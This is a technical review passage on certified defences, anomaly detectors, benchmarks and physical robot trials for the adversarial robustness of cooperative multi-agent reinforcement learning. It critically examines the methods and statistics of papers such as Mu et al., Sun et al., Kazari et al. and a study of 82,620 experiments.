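A certificate is a proof that a trained policy keeps the same action, or that its team keeps a minimum reward, under every perturbation up to a stated limit, including untested ones. It therefore limits how bad the worst case can be, whereas attack experiments show only that the worst case is at least as bad as the harm they caused.

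### Randomised smoothing

It is hard to prove how a large neural network responds to every observation near a given one. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the policy with one that is easier to analyse. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the method for image classifiers in 2019. For one agent it has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the observation and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
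2. Run the trained policy on every copy and count the actions it chooses.
3. Take the most frequent action. This rule is the smoothed policy.
4. Use the counts to calculate a lower limit *p<sub>A</sub>* on the true probability of that action and an upper limit *p<sub>B</sub>* on the probability of the runner-up.

The smoothed policy then keeps its action for every change of observation no longer than

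$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*. *R* is the certified radius. It uses the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The method works because the noisy copies cover a wide region, and a small shift of that region changes the frequencies of the actions only a little.

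Suppose a drone measures its altitude, σ is 0.1 metres, and the policy chooses to hover in 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies of the measurement. At 99% confidence, *p<sub>A</sub>* is about 0.893 and *p<sub>B</sub>* at most 0.107, so the radius is about 12 centimetres. If the policy chooses to hover in only 5,500 copies, the radius shrinks to about one centimetre.

The guarantee covers the smoothed policy, not the original one, so the drone must use the smoothed policy in flight, which takes thousands of network evaluations per decision. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities but makes the policy's choices less accurate.

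Research on certificates for reinforcement learning began with single agents and is ongoing. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) guarantees a minimum for a risk-sensitive measure of reward. Training a policy to avoid risk generally raised this minimum, but too much caution lowered it.

### Many certificates at once

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended smoothing to cooperating teams, which they believe nobody had done before. They calculate a radius for each agent and take the smallest as the team's limit. The guarantee holds even if an adversary perturbs every agent's observation up to this limit, so it does not require knowing *m* or which agents are perturbed.

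However, each radius comes from random samples and may be wrong. If each certificate has a 1% chance of being false, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one of ten independent certificates is false. Over 100 steps, a team of ten needs 1,000 certificates. At least one of them would almost certainly be false, and on average ten would be.

The simplest correction divides the permitted error α by the number of tests. Mu and colleagues consider this too strict and use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false certificates among those issued. Each agent has a p-value, which is small when the samples give strong evidence that the agent chooses its favourite action at least half the time. The procedure sorts the *n* p-values, finds the last position *i* at which the p-value is at most *i*α/*n*, and accepts all the agents up to that position. Here is an example with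 four agents and α = 0.01:

| Agent | p-value | Accepted without correction (limit 0.01) | Accepted with α divided by four (limit 0.0025) | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Accepted by Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | Yes | Yes | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | Yes | No | 0.005 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.007 | Yes | No | 0.0075 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.03 | No | No | 0.01 | No |

Before running the procedure, Mu and colleagues multiply each agent's p-value by that agent's importance. Importance is the estimated team value of the current joint action minus the average value when that agent's action varies and the other agents' actions stay the same. They do this to account for agents whose actions hardly affect the team's reward.

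This step weakens the guarantee. Suppose agent 3 has importance 5, agent 4 has importance 0.2 and the others have importance 1. The products for agents 3 and 4 are 0.035 and 0.006, so agent 4 now passes and agent 3 fails. The algorithm drops agents that fail and reports the smallest radius among the rest, so the reported radius may not cover the most important agent. The formula makes the test easier for agents with little impact, although Mu and colleagues describe the effect as ignoring them. An agent with zero importance passes regardless of the evidence. Importance also depends on the units of reward, so doubling all the rewards can change which agents pass even though their policies are the same.

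The strict correction would often have made little difference. In the drone example, lowering the permitted error from 1% to 0.001%, enough for 1,000 tests, reduces the radius only from 12.4 to 12.1 centimetres. The correction makes a larger difference for agents that choose their most frequent action only slightly more than half the time.

### From certified actions to team reward

A changed action does not always lower the team's reward, so Mu and colleagues also bound the reward directly. Their algorithm searches a tree of possible episodes. When an agent passes the test at a step, the search follows only its most frequent action. Otherwise it follows the two most frequent actions, which may lead to different states. The lowest total reward in the tree is the guaranteed reward, and the guarantee holds for perturbations up to the smallest radius found during the search.

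The radius for a step with two actions ensures only that the two together keep a probability of at least one half. A third action could still be the most frequent, for example if the shares are 26%, 25% and 49%. Requiring a combined probability of at least two thirds would prevent this, because one of the two actions would then have at least a third and no other action could have more. This would reduce the radius at such steps by about 0.43σ.

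Mu and colleagues tested teams of two and four agents with 10,000 noisy samples per decision:

| Training method and task | Agents | Limit, σ = 0.03 | Limit, σ = 0.1 | Guaranteed reward, σ = 0.1 | Reward under gradient attack, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers | 2 | 0.0117 | 0.0309 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| QMIX, Checkers | 2 | 0.0144 | 0.0384 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| VDN, Switch | 4 | 0.0147 | 0.036 | 14 | 14.4 |
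| QMIX, Switch | 4 | 0.0173 | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

(For VDN in Switch with σ = 0.06, the paper gives a limit of 0.284. This must be a misprint, because 10,000 samples cannot certify more than about 0.2 at that noise level, even if they all agree.)

If the certificates are valid, the attack and the guarantee together narrow the worst case to a small range. For VDN in Switch, the lowest reward an adversary could cause is between 14 and 14.4. But a guaranteed reward is only useful if it is high enough for the task. In Switch, QMIX has a slightly larger certified limit than VDN, but its guaranteed reward is −20.

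The limits are small compared with the perturbations used in attacks that defeat teams. In the strongest attack by Lin and colleagues, the changes to the Stalker's observation had an average ℓ2 norm of at least 0.85, more than 20 times the largest limit in the table. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

The search also grows quickly with the number of agents. If three agents each have two possible actions, there are eight joint actions per step and about a billion possible ten-step episodes. Mu and colleagues prune branches that cannot lower the minimum, but this works only when rewards are not negative. They report tests with four and ten agents in a traffic simulation. It is unclear whether anyone has certified a team much larger than ten, such as the 64 agents in RoMFAC's battle.

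### Voting on messages

A certificate against small changes in observations gives little protection to agents that exchange messages, because an attacker can replace a message completely. One false message can also mislead every agent that receives it. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) proves bounds that reflect this effect in a simpler setting, where *n* agents repeatedly choose among fixed options and no state changes. The bound on the team's loss contains a term equal to the amount of corruption times *n* under one way of sharing information, but the factor *n* disappears under another. If the agents can independently verify enough observations, they can find the best option no matter how much the attacker corrupts. In most multi-agent tasks, agents have no such check and must compare messages against each other.

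Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) base a guarantee on this comparison in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*. In their Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), an agent receives *n* − 1 messages, and an attacker may replace up to *k* of them with anything, where *k* must be less than half of *n* − 1. (They write *N* and *C* for *n* and *k*.) During training, the agent acts on *b* randomly selected messages at each step. In use, it runs the same policy on every possible selection of *b* messages and takes the action the policy chooses most often.

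With ten agents, each receives nine messages, which form 36 pairs. If two messages are false, 21 pairs are clean and 15 contain at least one false message. An action with at least 16 votes must therefore have the support of at least one clean pair. In general, the winning action needs more than

$$\binom{n-1}{b}-\binom{n-1-k}{b}$$

votes. An agent can check this condition at every step. The table shows what can happen if the attacker determines the votes of all 15 contaminated pairs:

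| Votes from clean pairs | Votes from contaminated pairs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 17 north, 4 east | 15 south | North wins with 17 votes, and the condition holds |
| 17 north, 4 east | 15 east | East wins with 19 votes, and the condition holds |
| 12 north, 9 east | 15 south | South wins with 15 votes, and the condition fails |

The guarantee ensures that at least one clean pair supports the winning action, but the second row shows that the attacker can still make an action win when most clean pairs oppose it.

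Sun and colleagues use this condition to derive a guarantee on reward. If it holds at every step, the attacked agent earns at least as much as the worst it could earn by acting on randomly chosen clean messages. They suggest estimating this minimum by running the policy without an attack. But one of their tasks has 28 pairs of messages and 200 steps, so there are about 10²⁸⁹ possible sequences of pairs, and ordinary runs are unlikely to come near the worst one.

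For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, AME takes the median. If more than half the selections are clean, the median stays within the range of actions that clean messages lead to, but an action in that range can still be unsafe. If clean messages lead to speeds of 40 or 50 miles per hour, 45 is probably safe too, but if they lead to steering left or right around an obstacle, the median may steer straight into it.

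Smaller selections tolerate more false messages but give the agent less information for each vote. For a team of ten with continuous actions, the numbers are:

| Messages per selection (*b*) | Selections | Most false messages with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 2 |
| 3 | 84 | 1 |
| 4 | 126 | 1 |
| 5 or more | 126 or fewer | 0 |

The method should be feasible for larger teams. With 64 agents and *b* = 2, there are 1,953 pairs of messages, and the guarantee allows 18 false messages out of 63. If that is too many pairs, an agent can vote with a random sample of them, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

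### More false messages than the method allows

AME's check depends on the assumed limit *k*, so it does not detect when that limit is wrong. If the agent in the team of ten expects at most two false messages but receives three, 21 pairs contain a false message. If all 21 vote for south, south wins and passes the 16-vote check, although no clean pair supports it.

In the experiments, exceeding the limit did less harm than this. Sun and colleagues tested AME with nine agents searching for food and ten managing stocks of goods, using *b* = 2 and five training runs. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning sent false messages to one agent. With one or two false messages, that agent's reward stayed close to its level without an attack. With three, it still did better than an undefended agent or one that had trained against attacks. The undefended agents sometimes received less reward than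 agents that did not communicate.

In a third task, nine agents classified handwritten digits together, and AME still performed well when random noise replaced six of the eight messages an agent received. Such noise is much easier to withstand than six coordinated false messages. In the first two tasks, agents' actions do not affect one another, so the results provide little evidence about teams in which a misled agent also hinders its teammates.

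*Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) criticises the assumption that only a limited number of message channels are perturbed and proposes a method with guaranteed lower bounds, meant for more complex cases. But if an attacker can replace every message with anything, the messages carry no reliable information, and in the worst case an agent can do no better than act on its own observations.

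### Judging each message

Voting treats all messages equally, even when an agent has reason to doubt one of them. For example, an agent that has just searched a location and found nothing should distrust a message that the target is there. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) presents ADMAC, a method that uses such evidence. The agent first scores each action using its own observations and memory. Each message then raises or lowers these scores, and a reliability weight between 0 and 1 from a separate network scales the message's effect.

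Suppose the agent's own scores are 1 for left and 0 for right. An honest message adds 0.5 to left, and a false one subtracts 2 from left and adds 2 to right. If both messages have weight 1, the agent goes right with probability 92%. If the false message instead has weight 0.1, the agent goes left with probability 75%.

To train the reliability network, Yu and colleagues mix normal messages with random and adversarial ones. They label a message reliable if it favours the action the agent would most probably choose without perturbation. A false message that favours this action therefore counts as reliable, which makes sense because it does no harm at that moment.

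ADMAC performed best overall in a comparison with AME, adversarial training and an undefended method on three tasks with five agents, with each method trained five times. AME gave some protection but did badly even without an attack, because voting suppresses information that only one agent has. In one task, for example, each agent knows the location of its own treasure and needs another agent to collect it. If each vote uses one of the four messages an agent receives, only one vote in four can reflect the location of a particular treasure.

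The attacks in this comparison also exceeded AME's limit. With five agents, AME allows one false message out of four. Yu and colleagues changed each message independently with a probability of up to *p*. At *p* = 0.3, an agent receives two or more false messages 35% of the time, so AME's guarantee did not apply to about a third of its decisions.

ADMAC has no guarantee at any level. Yu and colleagues prove only that lowering a message's weight reduces its effect on the actions to which it gives the highest and lowest scores, and a message with extreme scores can outweigh the others even at a low weight. A version with a perfect reliability network did better still, so errors in judging reliability cause part of the remaining harm. Yu and colleagues also concede that reliability is hard to judge when a message contains information that no other agent has. Voting and active defence therefore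 both have trouble with such messages, which are often the most useful.

Repairing messages is riskier than giving them less weight. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) proposes a two-stage filter that identifies malicious messages and tries to reconstruct the originals. In a later comparison, *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that this filter lowered a team's win rate to 80.9% because it altered correct messages.

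### Detecting abnormal teammates

An agent can also look for signs of compromise in what its teammates do. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train each agent to predict every teammate's next action from its own observations. Unlike the beliefs in EIR-MAPPO, these predictions do not feed into the policies. At each step, the detector computes

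$$\log\frac{p(\text{action taken})}{p(\text{most probable action})}$$

and averages it over recent steps. If the prediction is 60% attack, 30% retreat and 10% wait, the score is 0 for attacking, −0.69 for retreating and −1.79 for waiting. The agent considers its teammate compromised when the average falls below a threshold.

The detector uses only the teammate's behaviour, so it applies whether an attacker has altered the teammate's observations or its actions. Kazari and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it rates an attacked case as more suspicious than a normal one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

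| Task | Team size | Altered actions | Altered observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, 2s3z | 5 | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft II, MMM | 10 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Simple Tag | 3 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 5 | 0.979 | 0.873 |

Altered observations were harder to detect than direct control of an agent in every task, though only slightly in StarCraft. An agent with altered observations still runs its trained policy, so its behaviour may look more normal.

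An attacker that knows the detector can choose harmful actions that keep the expected score above the threshold. Kazari and colleagues formulate a relaxed version of this attacker's problem and prove that its best solution does at least as much harm as any attack of this kind, so the harm it does is an upper limit on undetected harm. But they search for that solution with reinforcement learning, which may miss it and so underestimate the limit.

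*Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) adapts the detector to continuous actions. Each observer predicts a Gaussian distribution over a teammate's action, and the score measures how far the actual action lies from the centre. If the prediction is right, a normal teammate's score has mean −*d*/2 and variance *d*/2 in every situation, where *d* is the number of action components. The detector adds up deviations from this mean until they cross a threshold, so small but persistent changes also raise an alarm. It also reacts when a teammate is more predictable than usual. In four environments with four to ten agents, the AUC was over 0.95 against the most harmful attacks.

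Both detectors are designed for one compromised agent, although Kazari and colleagues say that they also work for several. With several perturbed agents, some observers may themselves have false observations and make wrong predictions about unperturbed teammates. An unperturbed agent may also look abnormal when it responds to a perturbed one, because the detector learned from a team in which every agent behaved normally.

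Combining the observers' verdicts raises the problem of multiple tests again. If nine observers each independently raise a false alarm against a healthy teammate in 1% of episodes, at least one does so in 8.6% of episodes. Requiring two observers to agree, one of the options in the 2025 paper, reduces this to 0.3%, but two compromised observers could then have a healthy agent removed. The required number of votes must therefore be larger than the number of compromised agents, but small enough for the healthy observers to reach on their own. Both conditions can hold only if fewer than half the agents are compromised, and the designer still has to choose the number of votes without knowing *m*.

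## A large benchmark study and trials on physical robots

Most attack and training experiments use one kind of perturbation in one simulator, so their results may not carry over to other perturbations or tasks. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, made an early attempt at a broader test. Their framework, MARLSafe, attacks a team in three ways. The state test alters observations with a single gradient step and a perturbation limit of 0.05. The action test trains one agent as a "traitor" that minimises the team's reward. The reward test interferes with training by reversing the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in each episode. These are the win rates over 32 StarCraft battles:

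| Battle | Algorithm | No attack | State test | Action test | Reward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z (5 agents) | QMIX | 97% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2s3z (5 agents) | MAPPO | 100% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| 11m (11 agents) | QMIX | 100% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| 11m (11 agents) | MAPPO | 100% | 31% | 0% | 0% |

Guo and colleagues write that the state test lowered win rates below 15%, but their figures show this only for QMIX. MAPPO teams still won some battles with altered observations and lost every battle with a traitor, so a fair result in one test did not predict a fair result in the other. But two battles and two algorithms are too few to establish a pattern.

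### What the 82,620 experiments were

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes the comparison on a much larger scale. The researchers trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO (a relative of MAPPO for agents that need different policies). They trained without perturbations and changed one of 15 training settings at a time, such as the learning rate, which gave 34 versions. They trained each version with five random seeds on 18 tasks and tested it under 27 conditions:

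$$5\times 34\times 18\times 27=82{,}620$$

The "experiments" are therefore tests, and by this count there are 3,060 trained teams. The formula has no separate factor for the three algorithms, so it is unclear how the 34 versions divide among them. The work took about 230,000 hours on graphics processors.

| Environment | Tasks | What the agents control | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DexHand | 6 | Two robotic hands that push, swing, stack or throw objects | 80 |
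| Quads | 6 | Quadrotors that fly in formation, avoid obstacles or swap places | 1,600 |
| Traffic | 3 | Signals on a 5×5 grid of junctions, or vehicles in a line | 1,000 |
| Voltage | 3 | 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters in a power network | 200 |

All four environments are simulators, although the paper calls them "real-world environments". DexHand and Quads model real robots, and Voltage uses public data from power networks. Traffic has the weakest connection to reality. Its signal task uses an artificial grid. The original collection also includes a model of 28 junctions in Monaco, but the researchers left it out because its agents have different kinds of observations and actions.

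### Thirteen perturbations, during and after

Twelve of the 13 perturbations affect either observations or actions, through random noise, a greedy attack based only on the present step, or an attack trained to do harm over time. Each of these six combinations has two versions, one that perturbs all agents with ε = 0.1 and one that perturbs a single agent with ε = 0.2. The thirteenth perturbation changes the environment, for example the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity, and only the worst of 50 sampled variations counts.

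For observations, ε limits the size of the alteration. For actions, it is the probability that the adversary's action replaces the agent's own. In a team of two, the two scopes therefore replace the same average number of actions per step, 0.2. In the network with 38 inverters, perturbing everyone replaces 3.8 actions per step and perturbing one agent still replaces only 0.2. (For the learned attack on a single agent's actions, the paper's appendix gives a probability of 1 instead of 0.2. That would make the agent fully Byzantine and the test far more severe.)

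The researchers measured each perturbation's effect twice. Robustness is the reward the team earns while the perturbation continues. Resilience is the reward it earns afterwards, starting from the state into which the perturbation has brought it:

$$\text{robustness}=\mathbb E_u\left[V_{\pi,u}(s_0)\right]\qquad\text{resilience}=\mathbb E_u\left[V_\pi(s_u)\right]$$

Here *u* is the perturbation, *s*<sub>0</sub> is a normal starting state and *s<sub>u</sub>* is the state the perturbed team reached. The 13 tests of each kind and one test without a perturbation make 27 conditions.

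Two examples with pairs of quadrotors show how the measures can differ. In one, small errors in both quadrotors' observations kept them from holding their positions. They reached the area around their goals and then drifted, but flew accurately again once the errors stopped, so they were resilient without being robust. In the other, the pair coped with extra obstacles but did badly after the obstacles had gone. Both quadrotors now started unusually close to the goal, and one accelerated too hard and overshot it. (The appendix has the headings of these examples the wrong way round.)

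The resilience test probably misses some lasting harm because it begins a new episode, which clears any memory the agents have. A real agent with a memory would still hold the false observations it received before the perturbation stopped.

### One agent or all of them

To test whether robustness to one perturbation carries over to another, the researchers calculated the correlation between each pair of perturbations. A correlation near 1 means that the teams that earn most under one perturbation also earn most under the other. The researchers then compared pairs with the same scope (both on all agents, or both on one) with pairs of different scope. The average correlation differed significantly between the two groups in an analysis of variance, with *F*(1,142) = 4.36 for robustness and 7.00 for resilience (*p* < 0.05 for both).

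The paper concludes that perturbations of single agents and of all agents are "uncorrelated", but its test shows only that the average correlation differs between the two groups. That would also be true if the averages were, say, 0.8 and 0.7, and a team's result with every agent perturbed would then still be a good guide to its result with one agent perturbed.

Even the difference is uncertain, because the test seems to have counted each pair of perturbations at least twice. The figure of 142 implies 144 data points, but 12 perturbations form only 66 different pairs, so the test probably used both halves of a symmetric table. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the *F* values, to about 2.2 and 3.5, and significance at the 5% level requires about 4. The *F* values for the type of perturbation (observations, actions or environment) are 9.53 and 14.51, which would still be significant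 if halved. The advice to test altered observations and altered actions separately therefore has better support than the claim about scope.

Correlations also show only whether teams rank similarly under different perturbations, not how well they perform. The team that ranks first under two perturbations may still fail under the second if the others fail by more.

The correlation between performance with and without perturbations is more useful to a designer, and it was strong when a perturbation did little damage but weakened steadily as the damage grew. Training a team to do its task well therefore already provides much of the protection against small errors. This fits the battle between teams of 64, where RoMFAC's lead over the other defended teams came mainly from being stronger before any perturbation. A team's normal performance is a poor predictor of how it will do under severe perturbations.

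### Whether this contradicts training with every agent perturbed

RoMFAC trains with false observations for every agent and held up with anything from eight to 64 agents perturbed. The benchmark's conclusion seems to contradict this, but the two studies tested different limits. Zhou and Liu kept ε at 0.075 whatever the number of perturbed agents. The benchmark doubled ε when it perturbed only one:

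| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent perturbed | Not tested | Tested |
| All agents perturbed | Tested | Not tested |

Let *W*(*m*, ε) be the team's reward under the worst alteration of *m* agents' observations within ε, where the adversary chooses the agents. More agents or a larger limit can only help the adversary, so

$$W(n,0.1)\le W(1,0.1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad W(1,0.2)\le W(1,0.1)$$

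Neither inequality relates *W*(*n*, 0.1) to *W*(1, 0.2), the two cases that the benchmark compares. For example, ten drones may fly safely when all of them have altitude errors of 10 centimetres, while an error of 20 centimetres in any one drone may make it land on another.

The correlations also come from undefended teams that differ only in their settings, so the benchmark did not test whether defensive training with every agent perturbed protects a team when only one agent is perturbed. The researchers cite M3DDPG as a method whose training failed to give this protection, but there too the single agent's perturbation was larger than those used in training.

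One scope probably tests whether agents can act steadily despite small errors, and the other whether they can cope with a teammate that behaves strangely, which RoMFAC's penalty does not train them to do. Results for the two empty cells of the table would show how much of the difference comes from the number of agents and how much from the size of the error. The benchmark also did not test any number of perturbed agents between one and all. This hardly matters for a pair of quadrotors, but with 38 inverters it leaves 36 possible values of *m* untested.

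### Parameter sharing

In the benchmark, parameter sharing (one policy network for all agents) lowered performance on average, both with and without perturbations (*t*(161) = 7.01, *p* < 0.001). The researchers suggest that agents with different roles need different policies, which a single network learns less well. They also suggest that a shared policy depends on teammates following the same policy, so its performance drops more when a perturbation makes some of them behave differently.

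The published results do not test the second explanation, which concerns how perturbations spread between agents. Sharing lowered the reward even without a perturbation, so teams with sharing may have earned less under perturbation only because they were weaker to begin with. A direct test would perturb one agent in teams that earn equal rewards without perturbation, then compare how much the other agents' rewards or decisions change.

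There is also some doubt about the number of pairs in the statistical test. The test has 162 pairs of results, which matches 18 tasks, three algorithms and three measures (cooperation, robustness and resilience). But according to the appendix, HAPPO does not support parameter sharing, and the other two algorithms would supply only 108 pairs.

The effect of parameter sharing depends on the task. In additional tests without perturbations, sharing raised MAPPO's reward from 11.58 to 18.62 in a StarCraft battle with three marines, but lowered the reward from 28,280 to 19,273 in a simulated running robot whose joints have different jobs. The main text lists Traffic among the environments where agents need different strategies, but the appendix describes its agents as alike and reports that sharing helps there in combination with other settings. The paper's final recommendation is to share parameters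 only among similar agents.

In nine of the 18 tasks, changing a setting affected results more than changing the algorithm. Choosing the best settings for each task raised robustness by 35% on average, but this figure is probably optimistic because the researchers chose the settings using the same measures they reported. In a fairer test, they trained ERNIE with the settings that had suited undefended teams, and its robustness was 66% higher than with the default settings. A published gap between two defences may therefore partly reflect differences in tuning.

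The three algorithms had similar overall robustness, but MADDPG was more robust to perturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to perturbed observations. The researchers attribute MADDPG's strength to the random noise it adds to actions throughout training, which is plausible. They attribute the strength of MAPPO and HAPPO to a centralised critic, but MADDPG also has one.

### Ten robots in an arena

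Physical robots add errors that a simulator leaves out, such as wheel slip and inaccurate positioning. The AMI attack and the MIR3 defence, both discussed earlier, include trials with small wheeled e-puck2 robots. In both, ten robots start scattered around an indoor arena and must gather in one place, but one of them is hostile. The researchers trained all the policies in simulation and then ran them unchanged on the robots.

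| | AMI trial | MIR3 trial |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Five attacks on one kind of team | Seven ways of training a team |
| What the adversary controls | One robot's actions | One robot's actions |
| Runs | Ten per attack | Ten per training method |
| Average result | Attacker's reward 5.43 above the best competing attack | Team's reward 14.29% above the best competing method |

In their trial of AMI, Li and colleagues found that it had a statistically significant advantage over each of the four other attacks. The clearest sign of spread is in photographs of the robots' final positions. Under the other attacks, the hostile robot drove away and the remaining nine gathered as usual. Under AMI, one of the nine left the group and joined the hostile robot, whose behaviour is the only thing that can have misled it.

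The size of the effect is harder to judge because the attacker's reward is the distance between all the robots, and the published description gives no value for a team without an attacker to compare with the 5.43. The measure also combines direct harm with harm that spreads to teammates. Ten robots form 45 pairs, and a hostile robot that leaves alone separates nine of those pairs. If one teammate goes with it, the number rises to 16. Measuring only the distances among the nine other robots would isolate the spread.

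The MIR3 trial tested defences in the same situation. According to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, robots trained with MIR3 gathered in a two-by-two-metre arena without following the hostile one. With five of the competing defences, including ERNIE and EIR-MAPPO, the hostile robot misled one or more of the others. Undefended MADDPG robots failed completely and several malfunctioned, which had not happened in simulation. Physical errors may have contributed as much to this failure as the hostile robot did, and running the same robots without an adversary would separate the two causes.

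The trials are also valuable because every robot had slightly inaccurate observations and movements while one robot was hostile. Laboratory tests usually examine small errors in all agents separately from large errors in one agent, but a working system is likely to face both at once.

Ten runs can reveal a large difference between methods but are too few to rule out rare failures. If a team gathers successfully in all ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The ten runs also don't measure variation between training runs.

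The trials used one hostile robot out of ten, so they provide no evidence about the effect of more than one. The arena was too small to show how influence fades across a large network, and the task ended once the robots had gathered, so slow effects had no time to build up. Both trials replaced a robot's actions, so neither tested deliberately falsified observations.

This evidence comes largely from one group of researchers. Simin Li of Beihang University is first author on the benchmark study and on both papers with robot trials, and also worked on MARLSafe. Trials by an independent group, with different robots and a different task, would strengthen the evidence more than further trials of the same kind.

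### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these four works includes records from a deployed system. The results for traffic and power networks come from simulators, and the robots moved around a small arena under supervision. The four works therefore provide no evidence of whether, or how often, perturbations have spread between trained agents in working traffic signals, power grids or drone fleets.

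To show that a perturbation had spread between agents, an operator would need to know which agents received false data and when, and what the other agents observed and did. The operator would also have to estimate what those agents would have done otherwise, so a record of poor performance would not be enough. In a simulator, a tester can repeat an episode without the perturbation, but real traffic cannot be rerun under the same conditions. If a detector fails at one junction and a long queue then forms at the next, the second controller may have reacted badly to the first, or there may have been more cars.

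An operator with detailed logs could replay that morning in a simulator, once with the false readings and once with correct ones, and compare the decisions at the junctions whose detectors worked. The comparison would be only as reliable as the simulator, but it would use a real fault and the true number of affected agents. In the benchmark and the robot trials, the researchers chose that number.
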